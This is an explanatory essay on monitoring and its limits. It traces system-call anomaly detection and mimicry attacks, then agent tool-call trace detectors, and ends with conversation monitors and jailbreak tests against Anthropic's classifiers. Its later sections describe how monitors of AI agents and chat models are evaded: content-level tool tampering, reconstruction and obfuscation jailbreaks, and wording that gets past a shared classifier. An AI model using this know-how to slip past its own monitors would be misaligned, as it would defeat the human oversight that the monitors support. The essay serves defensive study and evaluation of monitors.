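*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) measured false alarms on a program that people were using. The detector now stored whole sequences of ten calls and scored each new sequence by the fraction of its calls that differed from the most similar stored one, so five differences gave a score of 0.5. A trace's score was that of its highest-scoring sequence, so a short attack could no longer be averaged away over a long run. Most of the successful attacks scored between 0.5 and 0.7. The decode attack again scored lowest, at 0.2 in its weakest run.

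Hofmeyr and colleagues ran the live test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's artificial intelligence laboratory, tracing the printing program on 77 machines for two weeks and collecting 2,766 print jobs. They drew 700 jobs at random as the record of normal behaviour, checked the other 2,066 against it, and repeated this 100 times. They set the threshold to give as few false alarms as possible while still catching the one attack they had for this program. This produced about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the record of normal behaviour to 1,400 jobs halved the false-alarm rate.

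With one attack a year, two false alarms a day would mean several hundred false alarms for each true one, and a computer runs many other programs that need watching. Hofmeyr and colleagues preferred to miss some attacks rather than raise more false alarms, because if several layers of defence miss attacks independently, each new layer reduces the chance that an intruder gets past all of them but adds its own false alarms to the total.

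Some of the false alarms were useful. When Hofmeyr and colleagues built the record from the first 700 jobs in order, as a real installation would, the remaining 2,066 jobs produced only six false alarms. Three came from printing through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. The other three came from attempts to print on a machine that lacked a file the printing system needed, so the jobs probably never printed. Hofmeyr and colleagues argued that these three were not really false alarms, since they revealed a fault that someone should fix. That is fair for the administrator who maintains the printers, but a security officer would still have spent time investigating an intrusion that hadn't happened.

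The test provides much less evidence about recall, because Hofmeyr and colleagues had only one attack on the printing program. Counting print jobs would have caught it, since it required about 1,000 in quick succession on a system that never handled more than 200 in a day. The databases from MIT and the University of New Mexico had few sequences in common, but of the 17 sequences in the attack that were missing from the MIT database, 16 were also missing from the New Mexico one. Normal behavior varied between the sites far more than the attack did, and Hofmeyr and colleagues suggested that a rule-based detector could use the sequences that both databases lacked as signatures.

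### Whether richer models do better

The 1998 detector treats a sequence that occurred once in training the same as one that occurred a million times. This seems to waste information about frequency, which many statistical methods available by the late 1990s could use. *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) compared four ways of modelling the same traces.

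The simplest method was the existing list of sequences, which the group called *stide*. A second method also treated rare sequences as suspicious. The third used RIPPER, a program that condenses the normal sequences into a smaller set of rules, and raised an alarm when a trace broke them. The most elaborate was a hidden Markov model, a technique from speech recognition. It treats a program as moving between states that an observer can't see, each with its own probabilities for the next call and the next state. It can represent a program that behaves differently at the start and end of a run, but it takes far more computing.

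The data were much better than those of 1996. Warrender and colleagues used eight programs, most of them with traces from normal use, and several kinds of attack. For sendmail alone they had 44.5 million calls from a working mail server, but they had no attacks on it because nobody knew of one that worked on that version. They also scored detection strictly. Some of their attacks replaced a standard program with a copy containing a back door, and they counted every run of the copy as an intrusion, even when nobody used the back door.

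Warrender and colleagues concluded that methods weaker than hidden Markov models would probably be adequate for this problem. How well a method worked also depended heavily on the program it monitored. However, most programs had only one attack script, which a method either caught or missed, so Warrender and colleagues had to combine results across programs to see any trade-off between misses and false alarms. With so few attacks, differences between the methods could easily go unnoticed.

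The simpler choice between the pairs used in 1996 and the whole sequences used in 1998 mattered more. Nearly all later researchers had used whole sequences when Hajime Inoue and Anil Somayaji compared the two methods in the NYS Cyber Security Conference's *Proceedings of the 2nd Annual Symposium on Information Assurance* (2007). One of their tests used traces of *named*, a server that translates internet names into numerical addresses. After 21 days of training and with a window of six, the whole-sequence method raised about nine false alarms a day, while the pair method raised about one every four days.

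The older method, based on pairs, did better because it generalises. It accepted about 9.4 million sequences that it could assemble from familiar pairs, while the whole-sequence detector accepted only the 958 it had seen. Inoue and Somayaji warned that such a broad definition of normal behaviour leaves more room for mimicry. The advantage was small on the printing program, which they attributed to too little training data from too many different machines. On *named*, though, the methods differed by a factor of 35. Neither uses probabilities, and the difference came from how each filled the gaps in its training data.

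### "Why 6?"

Hofmeyr and colleagues found that their detector needed a window of at least six calls to catch every attack they had. Other researchers also adopted six, but nobody knew why it worked until Tan and Maxion explained it in *Why 6?* (2002).

Stide checks only whether the contents of its window are on its list. Suppose a program's normal traces contain "open, read" and "read, close", but never "open, read, close". If an attack produces those three calls, Stide accepts them with a window of two, because both pairs are on its list, but raises an alarm with a window of three. Tan and Maxion used the term "minimal foreign sequence" for a sequence that never occurs in the training data although every shorter piece of it does.

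To test the idea, they generated a stream of a million events, mostly the numbers one to eight repeated over and over. They inserted minimal foreign sequences of two to nine events into a similar stream and ran stide with windows of two to fifteen. Stide detected every inserted sequence that fit within its window and no longer ones. A second detector, which estimated the probability of each event from the events just before it, caught every sequence at every window length, because the shorter pieces of each sequence were rare in the original stream, though not absent from it.

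So a richer model can detect anomalies that stide can't, which Warrender's comparison gave little reason to expect. But the harmless part of Tan and Maxion's stream contained only common sequences. That made the effect easy to see, and it also meant that the second detector had no rare harmless sequences to flag by mistake, whereas a real program produces many.

Six became the standard window length because of a single trace. Tan and Maxion examined eleven traces of attacks and faults in sendmail from the New Mexico data. Ten of them contained a foreign sequence of just two calls, so a window of two would have been enough to detect them. The eleventh, a run of the decode attack, contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long. Another group, working with different attacks, had already been surprised to find that a window of two was enough.

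So nobody can choose the right window from normal data alone, because foreign sequences occur only in traces the detector hasn't seen yet. Tan and Maxion thought that too long a window would only add computing time. That is true for recall, but longer windows also raise false alarms, because longer sequences are more likely to be new, whether an attacker or an ordinary user causes them. In Inoue and Somayaji's figures for *named*, the whole-sequence method went from nine false alarms a day with a window of six to 34 with a window of ten and more than 1,500 with a window of 32.

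Tan and Maxion also said they knew of no analysis showing that the unfamiliar sequences in the attack traces came from the attacks. The six calls in the decode trace might have been ordinary mail handling that was missing from the training data, in which case the field's best-known parameter was based on a false alarm.

Any monitor with a limited view has the same limitation as Stide. A conversation monitor that reads only the last few messages can't recognise a plan if every short stretch of it looks ordinary, however well the monitor judges each stretch.

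### What the test data hid

The New Mexico traces covered a handful of programs. The standard test data for network monitors at the time came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which ran large evaluations in 1998 and 1999 for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Recordings of a real network would have exposed private messages, and nobody could have said for certain which parts were attacks. The laboratory therefore built a simulated network modelled on an Air Force base, filled it with weeks of artificial everyday traffic, and launched attacks inside it. Researchers received labelled data for training and then had to find the attacks in new data.

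In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that nobody had shown that the artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the ways that trigger false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of malformed and puzzling traffic unrelated to attacks. If a simulation leaves this out, every detector will seem to raise fewer false alarms than it would in use, and nobody can tell from the test how many fewer. McHugh also complained that the evaluations had no clear unit for counting errors, a problem Axelsson had also encountered.

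A few years later, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a cruder fault in the 1999 data. In one routine header field, many of the attack packets had values that hardly ever appeared in the harmless traffic. These values came from how the laboratory had set up its simulation, not from the attacks. A detector that learned to spot them could score well on this data but would have been useless elsewhere.

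In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors based on machine learning while network operators used hardly any. They attributed the gap to the task rather than the algorithms. Machine learning is good at recognising more of what it has already seen, but an anomaly detector has to recognise attacks after seeing only normal traffic. Mistakes are also unusually harmful in intrusion detection. A bookshop loses very little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can compromise a whole network.

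Sommer and Paxson also pointed to a gap between "unusual" and "harmful". A detector can report that some traffic is strange, but it isn't trained to determine what the traffic means or whether the operator should act. The forwarding loop in the sendmail experiment is a good example. Sommer and Paxson advised giving a detector a narrow task and finding out what it has learned, instead of comparing scores on a shared data set.

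That argument was about network traffic, which varies enormously from hour to hour. It applies less to system-call monitors, which watch one program at a time, and more to any attempt to learn what a normal chat looks like. An agent with a fixed job falls between the two.

### Learning the routine of an AI agent

An agent that follows the same routine every day leaves a trace similar to a mail server's, and *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this similarity. The detector learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls from logs of normal runs. It sorts the tools into levels, allows tools on the same level to be called in any order, and divides each run into short units. A language model then writes rules about the contents of each unit. For an agent that directs patients to clinic departments, one rule might be that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A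 new run passes if its units are familiar and their contents satisfy the rules.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this clinic agent and on one that files purchase requests, using 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones for each. Half of the abnormal runs had steps in an unfamiliar order, and the rest had a familiar order but contents that didn't fit, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B writing and applying the rules, TraceAegis caught 97% of the abnormal clinic runs, compared with 78% for the same model without TraceAegis.

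However, TraceAegis also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 92.7% against 97.5% for the model alone. The reported figures are consistent with a test on 300 abnormal and 300 normal runs, in which TraceAegis would have raised about 23 false alarms and the model alone about six. When half the runs are abnormal, the extra abnormal runs that TraceAegis caught easily outweigh its extra false alarms. If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, about 1% of TraceAegis's alarms would be true, compared with nearly 4% for the model alone. Which detector is better depends on the base rate, and Liu and colleagues tested only one.

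Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the content rules, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 0.948 to 0.892. Without the levels and units, it fell to 0.499. This supports their explanation that a language model writes much better rules about short units than about whole runs. It doesn't show that order matters more than content. Half of the abnormal runs had a familiar order, so a check on order alone could have caught only half of them, yet the version without content rules caught 92%. The language model in that version must have been using something else, most likely the contents of the calls. The length of the runs may have helped too, since the normal clinic runs averaged 4.7 tool calls and the two kinds of abnormal run averaged 3.4 and 6.6.

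TraceAegis also did well in a trial at a technology company, where an internal team tampered with an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The agent has an unusually rigid routine, normally working through five stages in a fixed order. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 runs in which the team had disrupted its path, a recall of 94%. Recall doesn't measure how often TraceAegis would interrupt the agent's normal work.

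### When the tools are the same and the contents differ

Attackers often don't need to change the order of an agent's calls. If they alter a file the agent reads or the answer a tool returns, the agent may follow its usual steps on the altered material. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much a detector misses when it can't read the contents.

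The main data set contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, from 80 tasks. Some detectors received only metadata (tool names, the length of each response and a numerical code for the arguments). Others received sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, for the arguments and responses. With the same kind of neural network, the AUROC was 0.640 using metadata and 0.917 using embeddings.

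Zavrak represented each session as a graph with links between successive calls, so the neural network's input included their order. The links helped very little, since a network without them reached 0.896. The best result, 0.975, came from XGBoost, an older technique that combines many decision trees. Its input was each session's embeddings pooled together, which discards the order of the calls.

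The order of calls could reveal little in this test, because the attacks mostly changed the contents of calls and not which tools were called. The attacks of 1996 changed which calls were made rather than their contents, because an intruder's code in a mail server had to make calls of its own. An attacker who deceives an agent can let the agent make its usual calls for them. Small changes to the contents were also hard to detect. The neural network caught 87% of the attacks that changed both the inputs and the outputs of tools, but only 37% of those that changed the inputs alone, for instance by substituting one file path for another.

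Zavrak also found a new version of the Lincoln Laboratory problem. Researchers usually split their sessions at random into a training set and a test set, so sessions from the same task end up in both. The metadata detector's AUROC was 0.898 with a random split, but 0.640 when whole tasks were held back for the test. With the random split, it had learned which tools belonged to which task, and this was enough to recognise many of the attacked sessions. The content detector gained less from the random split, rising from 0.891 to 0.992 with the same type of network, but this still made it look nearly perfect.

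The harmless sessions also came from eight language models, while all the attacked sessions came from one, so a detector that reads text might partly be recognising that model's style. Zavrak could rule this out only for the metadata. On a second collection, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784. Even in the favourable test, XGBoost wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions, so if one session in 1,000 were an attack, only about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct.

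### Back to the kernel

Reading the contents of tool calls doesn't reveal everything either. A tampered-with tool can return a good answer to the agent while also copying a password file. The copying shows up in the tool's system calls but not in the conversation.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 through 4,047 sessions, each in its own isolated environment. They logged about 3,500 system-call events per session, along with the prompt, the tool descriptions and the transcript. The sessions included twelve kinds of attack. The harder of their two tests measured how well the detectors recognised a whole family of attacks that had been left out of the training data.

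The best detector in this test was a small language model fine-tuned on summaries of the system calls. It reached an AUROC of 0.922 without reading any of the conversation. Seven of the ten detectors did best with both layers. XGBoost, for example, scored 0.750 with the system calls alone and 0.850 with both. Falco, a widely used rule-based monitor, scored 0.572 with its standard rules, hardly better than guessing. Those rules describe attacks on ordinary servers, and an agent's normal work includes many actions that a server should never take.

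Some attacks were easier to detect from the application layer, and others from the system calls. When a tool secretly wrote stolen credentials to a log, detectors that read only the application layer averaged 0.586, and those that read only the system calls averaged 0.976. For attacks that planted misleading references in retrieved text, the application-layer detectors averaged 0.906 and the system-call detectors averaged 0.703. These attacks work entirely through the content of the text, so the system calls change little.

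The order of the calls again contributed little. King and colleagues mostly used counts as numerical features, such as the number of calls of each type and the number of distinct files and network addresses. They also tried models that took the raw stream of calls as input, including one that learned to predict the next call from the previous ones, and these did worse. System calls are still informative, but in this study the useful information was in the amount and target of the activity, whereas Forrest and colleagues had detected intruders in 1996 from the order of the calls.

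None of the three studies of agents found that the order of tool calls alone was enough to detect attacks. Order is most useful when the agent has a fixed routine and the attack disrupts it, as in the company trial of TraceAegis. A chat service has no such routine, so its monitor has to read what people write.

King and colleagues' detectors, like Zavrak's, classify a session after it has ended, so they can help an investigator but can't stop an attack. King and colleagues also labelled a session malicious only if the recordings contained the attack's effect, which favours detectors that use the same recordings. This may not matter much, because when they included sessions in which the agent had used the poisoned material without any recorded effect, each detector's AUROC either rose or fell by less than 0.05.

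Finally, they tried four detectors on a different agent, which used a Mistral model and different software. Three still worked well. The fourth's score fell to 0.662, and they traced the failure to a single feature, a count of temporary files. The first agent's software wrote such files in every session, harmless or not. The second agent's software wrote none in 57% of sessions, so the detector was relying on a pattern that was specific to the first agent's software and unrelated to attacks.

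## Attacks that imitate normal behaviour

Most of the attacks in these laboratory tests came from people who had no detector to evade. For example, the methods that Forrest and colleagues replayed in 1996 were older than the detector. Recall on such attacks measures how well a monitor detects people who don't try to evade it. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) asked how well a monitor detects someone who has studied it and shapes the attack so that its trace looks normal. They called this a mimicry attack.

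### Two sets of traces

Let A be the set of all traces that a monitor accepts without raising an alarm, and let M be the set of all traces that achieve some particular harmful goal. A trace that belongs to both sets does the harm and goes unnoticed. So the monitor is safe from mimicry, for that goal, only if the two sets have nothing in common:

A ∩ M = ∅

This is a much stricter test than recall. Suppose there are a thousand ways to reach the goal and the monitor catches 999. Its recall is 99.9% against attackers who pick a way at random, but zero against an attacker who has found the one it misses. That attacker can use the same way again and tell others about it.

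If a monitor checks only the order of system calls, the traces it accepts overlap heavily with M, the set of harmful traces. It records that a program tried to open a file, but not which file or whether the attempt succeeded, so one accepted trace can represent many different actions, some of them harmful. The monitor also accepts any trace made up of familiar short sequences, including some that the program's own code could never produce. Even a few hundred short sequences allow an unlimited number of long traces. M is also large, because there is usually more than one way to do damage, and plenty of unrelated activity can occur between the steps of an attack without changing the result.

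Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the monitor works, since the software of any popular product would leak sooner or later. They also assumed that the attacker can guess most of the record of normal behaviour by looking at other computers that run the same software, and can take over the program without leaving anything in the trace. Many attacks do meet this last condition, because corrupting a program's memory doesn't in itself require a system call. Critics later questioned the assumptions about guessing the record and leaving nothing in the trace.

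If a monitor remembers only the last few calls and somebody has described M, a computer can check whether A and M overlap. This took less than a second in Wagner and Soto's experiments. The check helps attackers, but a designer can also run it before anyone installs the monitor.

Wagner and Soto considered only anomaly detectors. They thought evading a rule-based detector was "child's play", because a slightly altered attack no longer matches the rule. For rule-based detectors, and for most conversation monitors, A (the set of behaviour that raises no alarm) is very large from the start.

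### One attack against one detector

Wagner and Soto experimented on pH, the later prototype from Forrest's group that slows suspicious programs down. They chose it mainly because it was the only system of its kind whose full source code they could get. They trained it on a file-transfer server, using hundreds of large downloads over two days. Then they picked a published attack on that server, more or less at random, and confirmed that pH detected it.

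Wagner and Soto could not hide this attack in its original form because three of the calls it relied on would always have caused a mismatch with the record of normal behaviour. They therefore changed the attack to avoid those calls. The variant was less convenient, but it would still have given the intruder lasting access to the machine with full rights. Within a few hours of work, they had a trace for this variant that caused no mismatches.

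Because there was no mismatch, no alarm threshold could have caught it. Stricter matching wouldn't have helped either, because stide, which checks whole sequences rather than the pairs of calls that pH stores, also accepted the trace. Judging by the false alarms that whole sequences caused on *named*, an administrator could have dealt with many false alarms from the stricter detector and still missed this attack.

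Wagner and Soto acknowledged that their experiment was small. They tested one attack on one server program, using one operating system in one configuration and one detector. They never built the variant into a working attack or ran it against a machine that pH was protecting. They also had access to the exact record of normal behaviour and did not test how well an outsider could guess it. They said the result was "enough to establish the presence of a risk", but not to measure it.

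The set-up may have favoured the detector, because the server handled only downloads during training. A server with more varied work would have had a larger record of normal behaviour, giving an attacker more to imitate.

### The price of a smaller overlap

Wagner and Soto advised designers to give the monitor more information, such as the arguments of each call (a file name, for example) and whether the call failed. They wanted the record of normal behaviour to be as small and precise as possible. They also asked researchers to analyse evasion in every paper that proposes a new detector, and to release their software so that others could attack it.

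Other groups took up the suggestion about arguments, with some success. Kruegel and colleagues designed a detector that examined only arguments. It caught Wagner and Soto's variant, although they didn't claim it would catch every mimicry attack. But processing extra information takes more computing time. Forrest and colleagues mention in their review of the field a detector that ran 4 to 10 times more slowly once it included arguments.

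It also causes false alarms, as Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argued in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*. Somayaji was not neutral, since he wrote pH and helped build the 1996 detector, but their analysis doesn't depend on who made it.

They start from all the states that a running program could be in, down to the contents of memory. Some of these states are safe and the rest are not. An ideal detector would see the whole state and could always tell which kind it was looking at. A real detector sees a few features, so it cannot distinguish between states that share those features and has to accept or reject them as a group. This gives two kinds of error:

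accepted states that are not safe = room for mimicry and other missed attacks

safe states that are not accepted = false alarms

Recording more features divides states into finer groups, so fewer unsafe states share a group with safe ones. But a detector that learns from observation must be trained on every normal group, or it will raise a false alarm when a missing one appears later. With a window of length w and c kinds of system call, the pair method distinguishes about wc² situations. A detector that also records the chain of functions leading to each call distinguishes vastly more, and would need far more training to cover the normal ones.

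Some designers avoided this by working out the accepted traces from the program's code instead of from observation. The detector then treats whatever the code permits as normal, so legitimate but unusual behaviour never sets off a false alarm. However, it also accepts every attack that abuses the program's own code, such as by using a hidden back door or a flawed password check. If two detectors record the same features, the one derived from code accepts everything that the one learned from observation accepts and more, so it is open to at least as much mimicry. In practice, detectors derived from code resisted mimicry better, but only because their designers had added more features.

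Inoue and Somayaji then went back to the attacks of 1996 and judged that only one of the successful ones, the syslog attack, could reasonably have used mimicry. That attack injected code into the mail program, and it was also the only one that a detector derived from code could reasonably have caught. The others relied on features already in the software, such as the leftover mail address in the decode attack. Inoue and Somayaji argued that researchers had strengthened detectors against a threat that concerned only one of these attacks, and that the detectors missed the rest as a result. They also pointed out that virus scanners and firewalls are widely used even though they are easy to get around. They thought training and false alarms had kept anomaly detectors out of use instead.

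The argument about coverage is persuasive, but the count of attacks is weaker evidence that mimicry is a minor threat. Attackers in 1996 had no detector to evade, so they had no reason to prefer flaws that permit mimicry. Wagner and Soto had predicted that attackers would adapt once a detector became common, and their test attack provided some support for this. It included code for escaping a common confinement measure, and the same code appeared in many unrelated attacks, apparently because people had copied it from one another.

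The dispute over whether these attacks were practical was about how much an attacker needs, and Forrest and colleagues listed several obstacles. The attacker has to inject code, which many flaws don't allow. The code may also be too long for the flaw. Wagner and Soto's example needed 128 additional calls to hide 8. The first steps of the attack may cause anomalies before the disguise begins. Finally, the attacker has to know what is normal on the target machine, which can differ greatly from site to site, as it did for the printing program. They acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly investigated how much protection these differences provide.

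Such differences may also protect less than they seem to. An attacker needs to know only enough of the record of normal behaviour to build one accepted trace, and Wagner and Soto suggested relying on the part that many machines share. Even a small shared part might be enough, depending on which sequences it contains.

Forrest and colleagues eventually conceded most of the argument. Other researchers had automated mimicry, and their review concludes that an attacker who can corrupt a program's memory can evade virtually any monitor based on system calls, if that monitor is the only defence. Later attacks also defeated detectors that recorded more about each call, such as where in the program it came from.

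### Detectors built on provenance graphs

Many newer detectors turn the system-call log into a provenance graph, which links each running program to the files it has read or written, the programs it has started and the network addresses it has contacted. The graph connects events far apart in time, so these detectors should be harder to evade than one that checks only six consecutive calls at a time.

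In 2023, Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren’t What You Do*, tested five detectors of this kind against mimicry. They evaded all five, 100% of the time, without changing the harmful actions. However, of the more than 100 attack recordings they used, 100 were repeated runs of a single attack, and the more realistic recordings, from a DARPA exercise, contributed only one intrusion. They also had to use their own versions of three of the detectors. Even so, the five detectors had quite different designs and shared a weakness that the older theory predicts. Each reduced a very large graph to a compact summary before assessing it, so attackers could exploit whatever the summary left out.

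Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues (2023), in *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions*, mostly assumed an attacker who knew less. This attacker could find out whether the detector flagged an attempt, but had only public statistics on how common programs behave. The attacks reduced detection rates by up to 59% across four detectors.

Several later detectors judge each program, file or connection separately instead of the graph as a whole, and their developers report that mimicry hardly affects them. In *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026), repeating the 2023 attack on one such detector caused no new misses and slightly more false alarms, probably because the activity meant to look harmless was out of place when seen close up. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable results under the same attack. In *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), a detector that uses a language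 model to read computer logs lost one of its 15 true alarms and gained three false ones, even under the heaviest version of the attack.

These results offer limited reassurance, because they show only that a new detector survives an attack developed against older ones. *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, by Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, measures how much the choice of attack matters for Flash, a detector that judges items one by one. A version of the older attack, modelled on the robustness test that Flash's developers had released, raised Flash's average recall from 72% to 85%. A more careful version of the older attack lowered it to 43%, and an attack that Nasr and colleagues designed for this type of detector lowered it to 8%.

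Across four such detectors, the attack lowered recall, the share of malicious items that a detector flags, by an average of 59 percentage points, to about 20%. When the attacker didn't know which detector was in use, recall fell by about 40 points. These figures don't translate directly into missed intrusions, because an analyst may need only one flagged item to discover an intrusion. But on three of the collections of recordings, Flash flagged none of the malicious items after the attack.

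The attack worked much less well on OpTC, a large set of recordings, where it lowered Flash's recall by only 11 points and that of another detector, Threatrace, by 6. Nasr and colleagues think the richer information in these recordings made evasion harder, which would support Wagner and Soto's advice. However, neither detector was of much use on OpTC even before any evasion. Flash found fewer than half of the malicious items. Threatrace flagged between 37% and 91% of the harmless ones, and a monitor that flags nearly everything is hard to evade but useless.

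All these attackers change their behaviour without tampering with the log. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection on individual computers, found that 28 of 38 papers on detectors from the provenance era either assumed the recorded evidence was trustworthy or left tampering out of scope. Tampering is less of a concern for an AI company, because it records conversations on its own servers, where users can't edit them.

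Heinzl and Nissl also describe intruders who work with legitimate tools already on the machine, which administrators use every day. The graphs these intruders leave look very much like those of ordinary administration. Some of this resemblance may come from how coarsely a detector represents activity, but some exists because the intruder and the administrator are doing the same things. The second kind of resemblance is the harder problem for conversation monitors.

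### Two kinds of overlap in conversations

The same two sets can easily be defined for conversations. A is the set of conversations that the monitor lets pass, and M is the set of conversations that help somebody do harm. People can phrase a request in so many ways that A and M almost certainly overlap for any general-purpose monitor, good or bad. It is therefore more useful to ask how much harm the conversations in the overlap enable, and how hard they are to find, than to ask whether the sets overlap.

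Nobody can compute this for conversations as Wagner and Soto did for pH. The operating system determines what each call does, so they could describe exactly which traces would achieve a given goal. No comparable description exists of the conversations that would help someone commit fraud, for example.

A conversation monitor has an advantage over pH because it can use the meaning of what people write. Much of the overlap in 2002 arose because the detector used only the names and order of calls. A monitor that can interpret the text can identify what a request is about and whether the surrounding sentences are related to it, so mixing in irrelevant material shouldn't fool it merely by changing the order of events. The results for the log-reading detector in *From Alerts to Intelligence* weakly support this. The detector had only 15 true alarms that the attack could suppress, the attack was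 designed for a different type of detector, and the test used computer logs rather than conversations.

In a chat, the attacker also controls less of the trace. An intruder who has taken over a server chooses every system call it makes, but a chat user writes only one side of the conversation. Any dangerous information the user gets from the model has to appear in a reply, so a monitor that reads replies can look for that information directly. This should work best for information with hardly any legitimate use, because a useful answer has to contain it in some form, however innocent the question looked.

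Attackers can still disguise misuse as normal conversation, which is mimicry in Wagner and Soto's sense. The answers that got past Anthropic's earlier output classifier are an example. Anthropic's exchange classifier follows Wagner and Soto's advice to give the monitor more information. This kind of overlap between misuse and normal use comes from the monitor's limits, so a better monitor can reduce it.

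Dual-use requests create an overlap between normal use and misuse that a better monitor can't remove. A pharmacist and a poisoner may both ask which common medicines are dangerous in combination, use the same words, and get the same answer. The poisoner isn't imitating a pharmacist, because both want the same information. The harm depends on what each of them does afterwards.

The Carleton analysis helps to show why this is a different problem. Inoue and Somayaji imagined an ideal detector that sees the whole state of the machine. Mimicry cannot succeed against it, because no single state is both safe and unsafe. But two identical conversations can differ in whether they lead to harm. The overlap is in the conversations themselves, so even a monitor that understood every word and had a flawless model of normal behaviour would have to treat them alike.

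The arithmetic of rare events gives the same result. If harmful and harmless users send the same request, the monitor flags both groups at the same rate, so recall r equals the false-positive rate f. With a base rate of b among the people who send this request, precision is then

br / (br + (1 − b)r) = b

The alarm adds nothing to what the operator already knew about people who ask such questions. If one in 1,000 of them intends harm, a monitor that flags the question will raise 999 false alarms for every true one, however capable it is. The operator can allow the request and accept some misuse, or block it and refuse the pharmacists too.

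The share of the overlap that is of this kind probably varies by subject. In security, defenders and criminals make many of the same requests, whereas few people have an honest reason to ask for the later steps in making a weapon. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 monitor had lower recall for cybersecurity than for biology, which is consistent with this difference, although the cybersecurity test cases may have been harder.

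Wagner and Soto's advice to keep the record of normal behaviour small is practical for an agent with a narrow job. A bank's customer-service agent has no reason to discuss medicines, so its operator can block the whole subject and inconvenience hardly anyone. The advice is of little use to a company whose assistant is meant to answer questions on any subject.

Conversation monitors also get less of the protection that Forrest and colleagues hoped diversity would provide. Every computer with a system-call monitor had its own record of normal behaviour, so a disguise that worked on one might fail on another. A large AI service may use the same monitor for millions of people. Once somebody finds wording that gets past it, others can use that wording until the company changes the monitor. But the company can make that change for everyone at once, which the owners of separate mail servers could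 not do.

If such knowledge spreads, it also changes the figures for ordinary operation. If half of the harmful users of the illustrative chat service learn to avoid its monitor, true alarms fall by half while the number of false alarms stays the same, so reviewers face 440 false alarms for every true one instead of 220. The operator can't easily notice this, because the total number of alarms barely changes.

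To judge a dual-use request, the operator needs evidence from outside the conversation. Some may be in the user's other conversations. For example, a question about medicines is more suspicious if the user has also asked about a relative's will. Other evidence has to come from outside the service, such as proof that the user works in a pharmacy, or the verification that OpenAI's access programme requires of security defenders.

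## Tests of monitors that read one conversation

Most published monitors read only a single exchange or conversation. Their designers choose which parts to read, how often, and what to treat as a sign of misuse. In tests of several designs, the results depended heavily on whether the monitor judged the user's request or what the model did in response.

### Judging an answer together with its question

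*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind. Anthropic built it to stop universal jailbreaks, because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers to many questions. The system's constitution lists both forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model wrote example prompts and answers for both lists. Anthropic then added translated, paraphrased and disguised versions and trained the input and output classifiers on the expanded set.

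The output classifier was given the answer but not the prompt. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated how likely the finished answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six.

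The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a narrower constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human testers had attacked the prototype, not this version, so no single system had been shown to combine a low refusal rate with resistance to thousands of hours of human attack.

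Later testing exposed a weakness in using two separate classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that got past both. In reconstruction attacks, the user scatters a forbidden request through harmless-looking material. In obfuscation attacks, the model answers in substituted terms that a reader can't interpret without the prompt. These disguises make the model less capable. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one disguise and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues found the difference between the disguises worrying because it suggests attackers could find one that weakens the model less.

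The exchange classifier helps against obfuscation because it reads the prompt along with the response, and the prompt shows what the substituted terms refer to. It also helps against reconstruction, since the model often reassembles the scattered request in its answer. Anthropic's input classifier worked well as the exchange classifier, so the company didn't need to train a new one.

Anthropic then paid people to attack four successive systems. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Again, the answers had to be at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

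| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

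The second row is weak evidence on its own. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The three systems that read the answer with its prompt are stronger evidence together, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system. Anthropic changed the conditions along the way, but raising the rewards and showing testers how it graded answers should have helped them.

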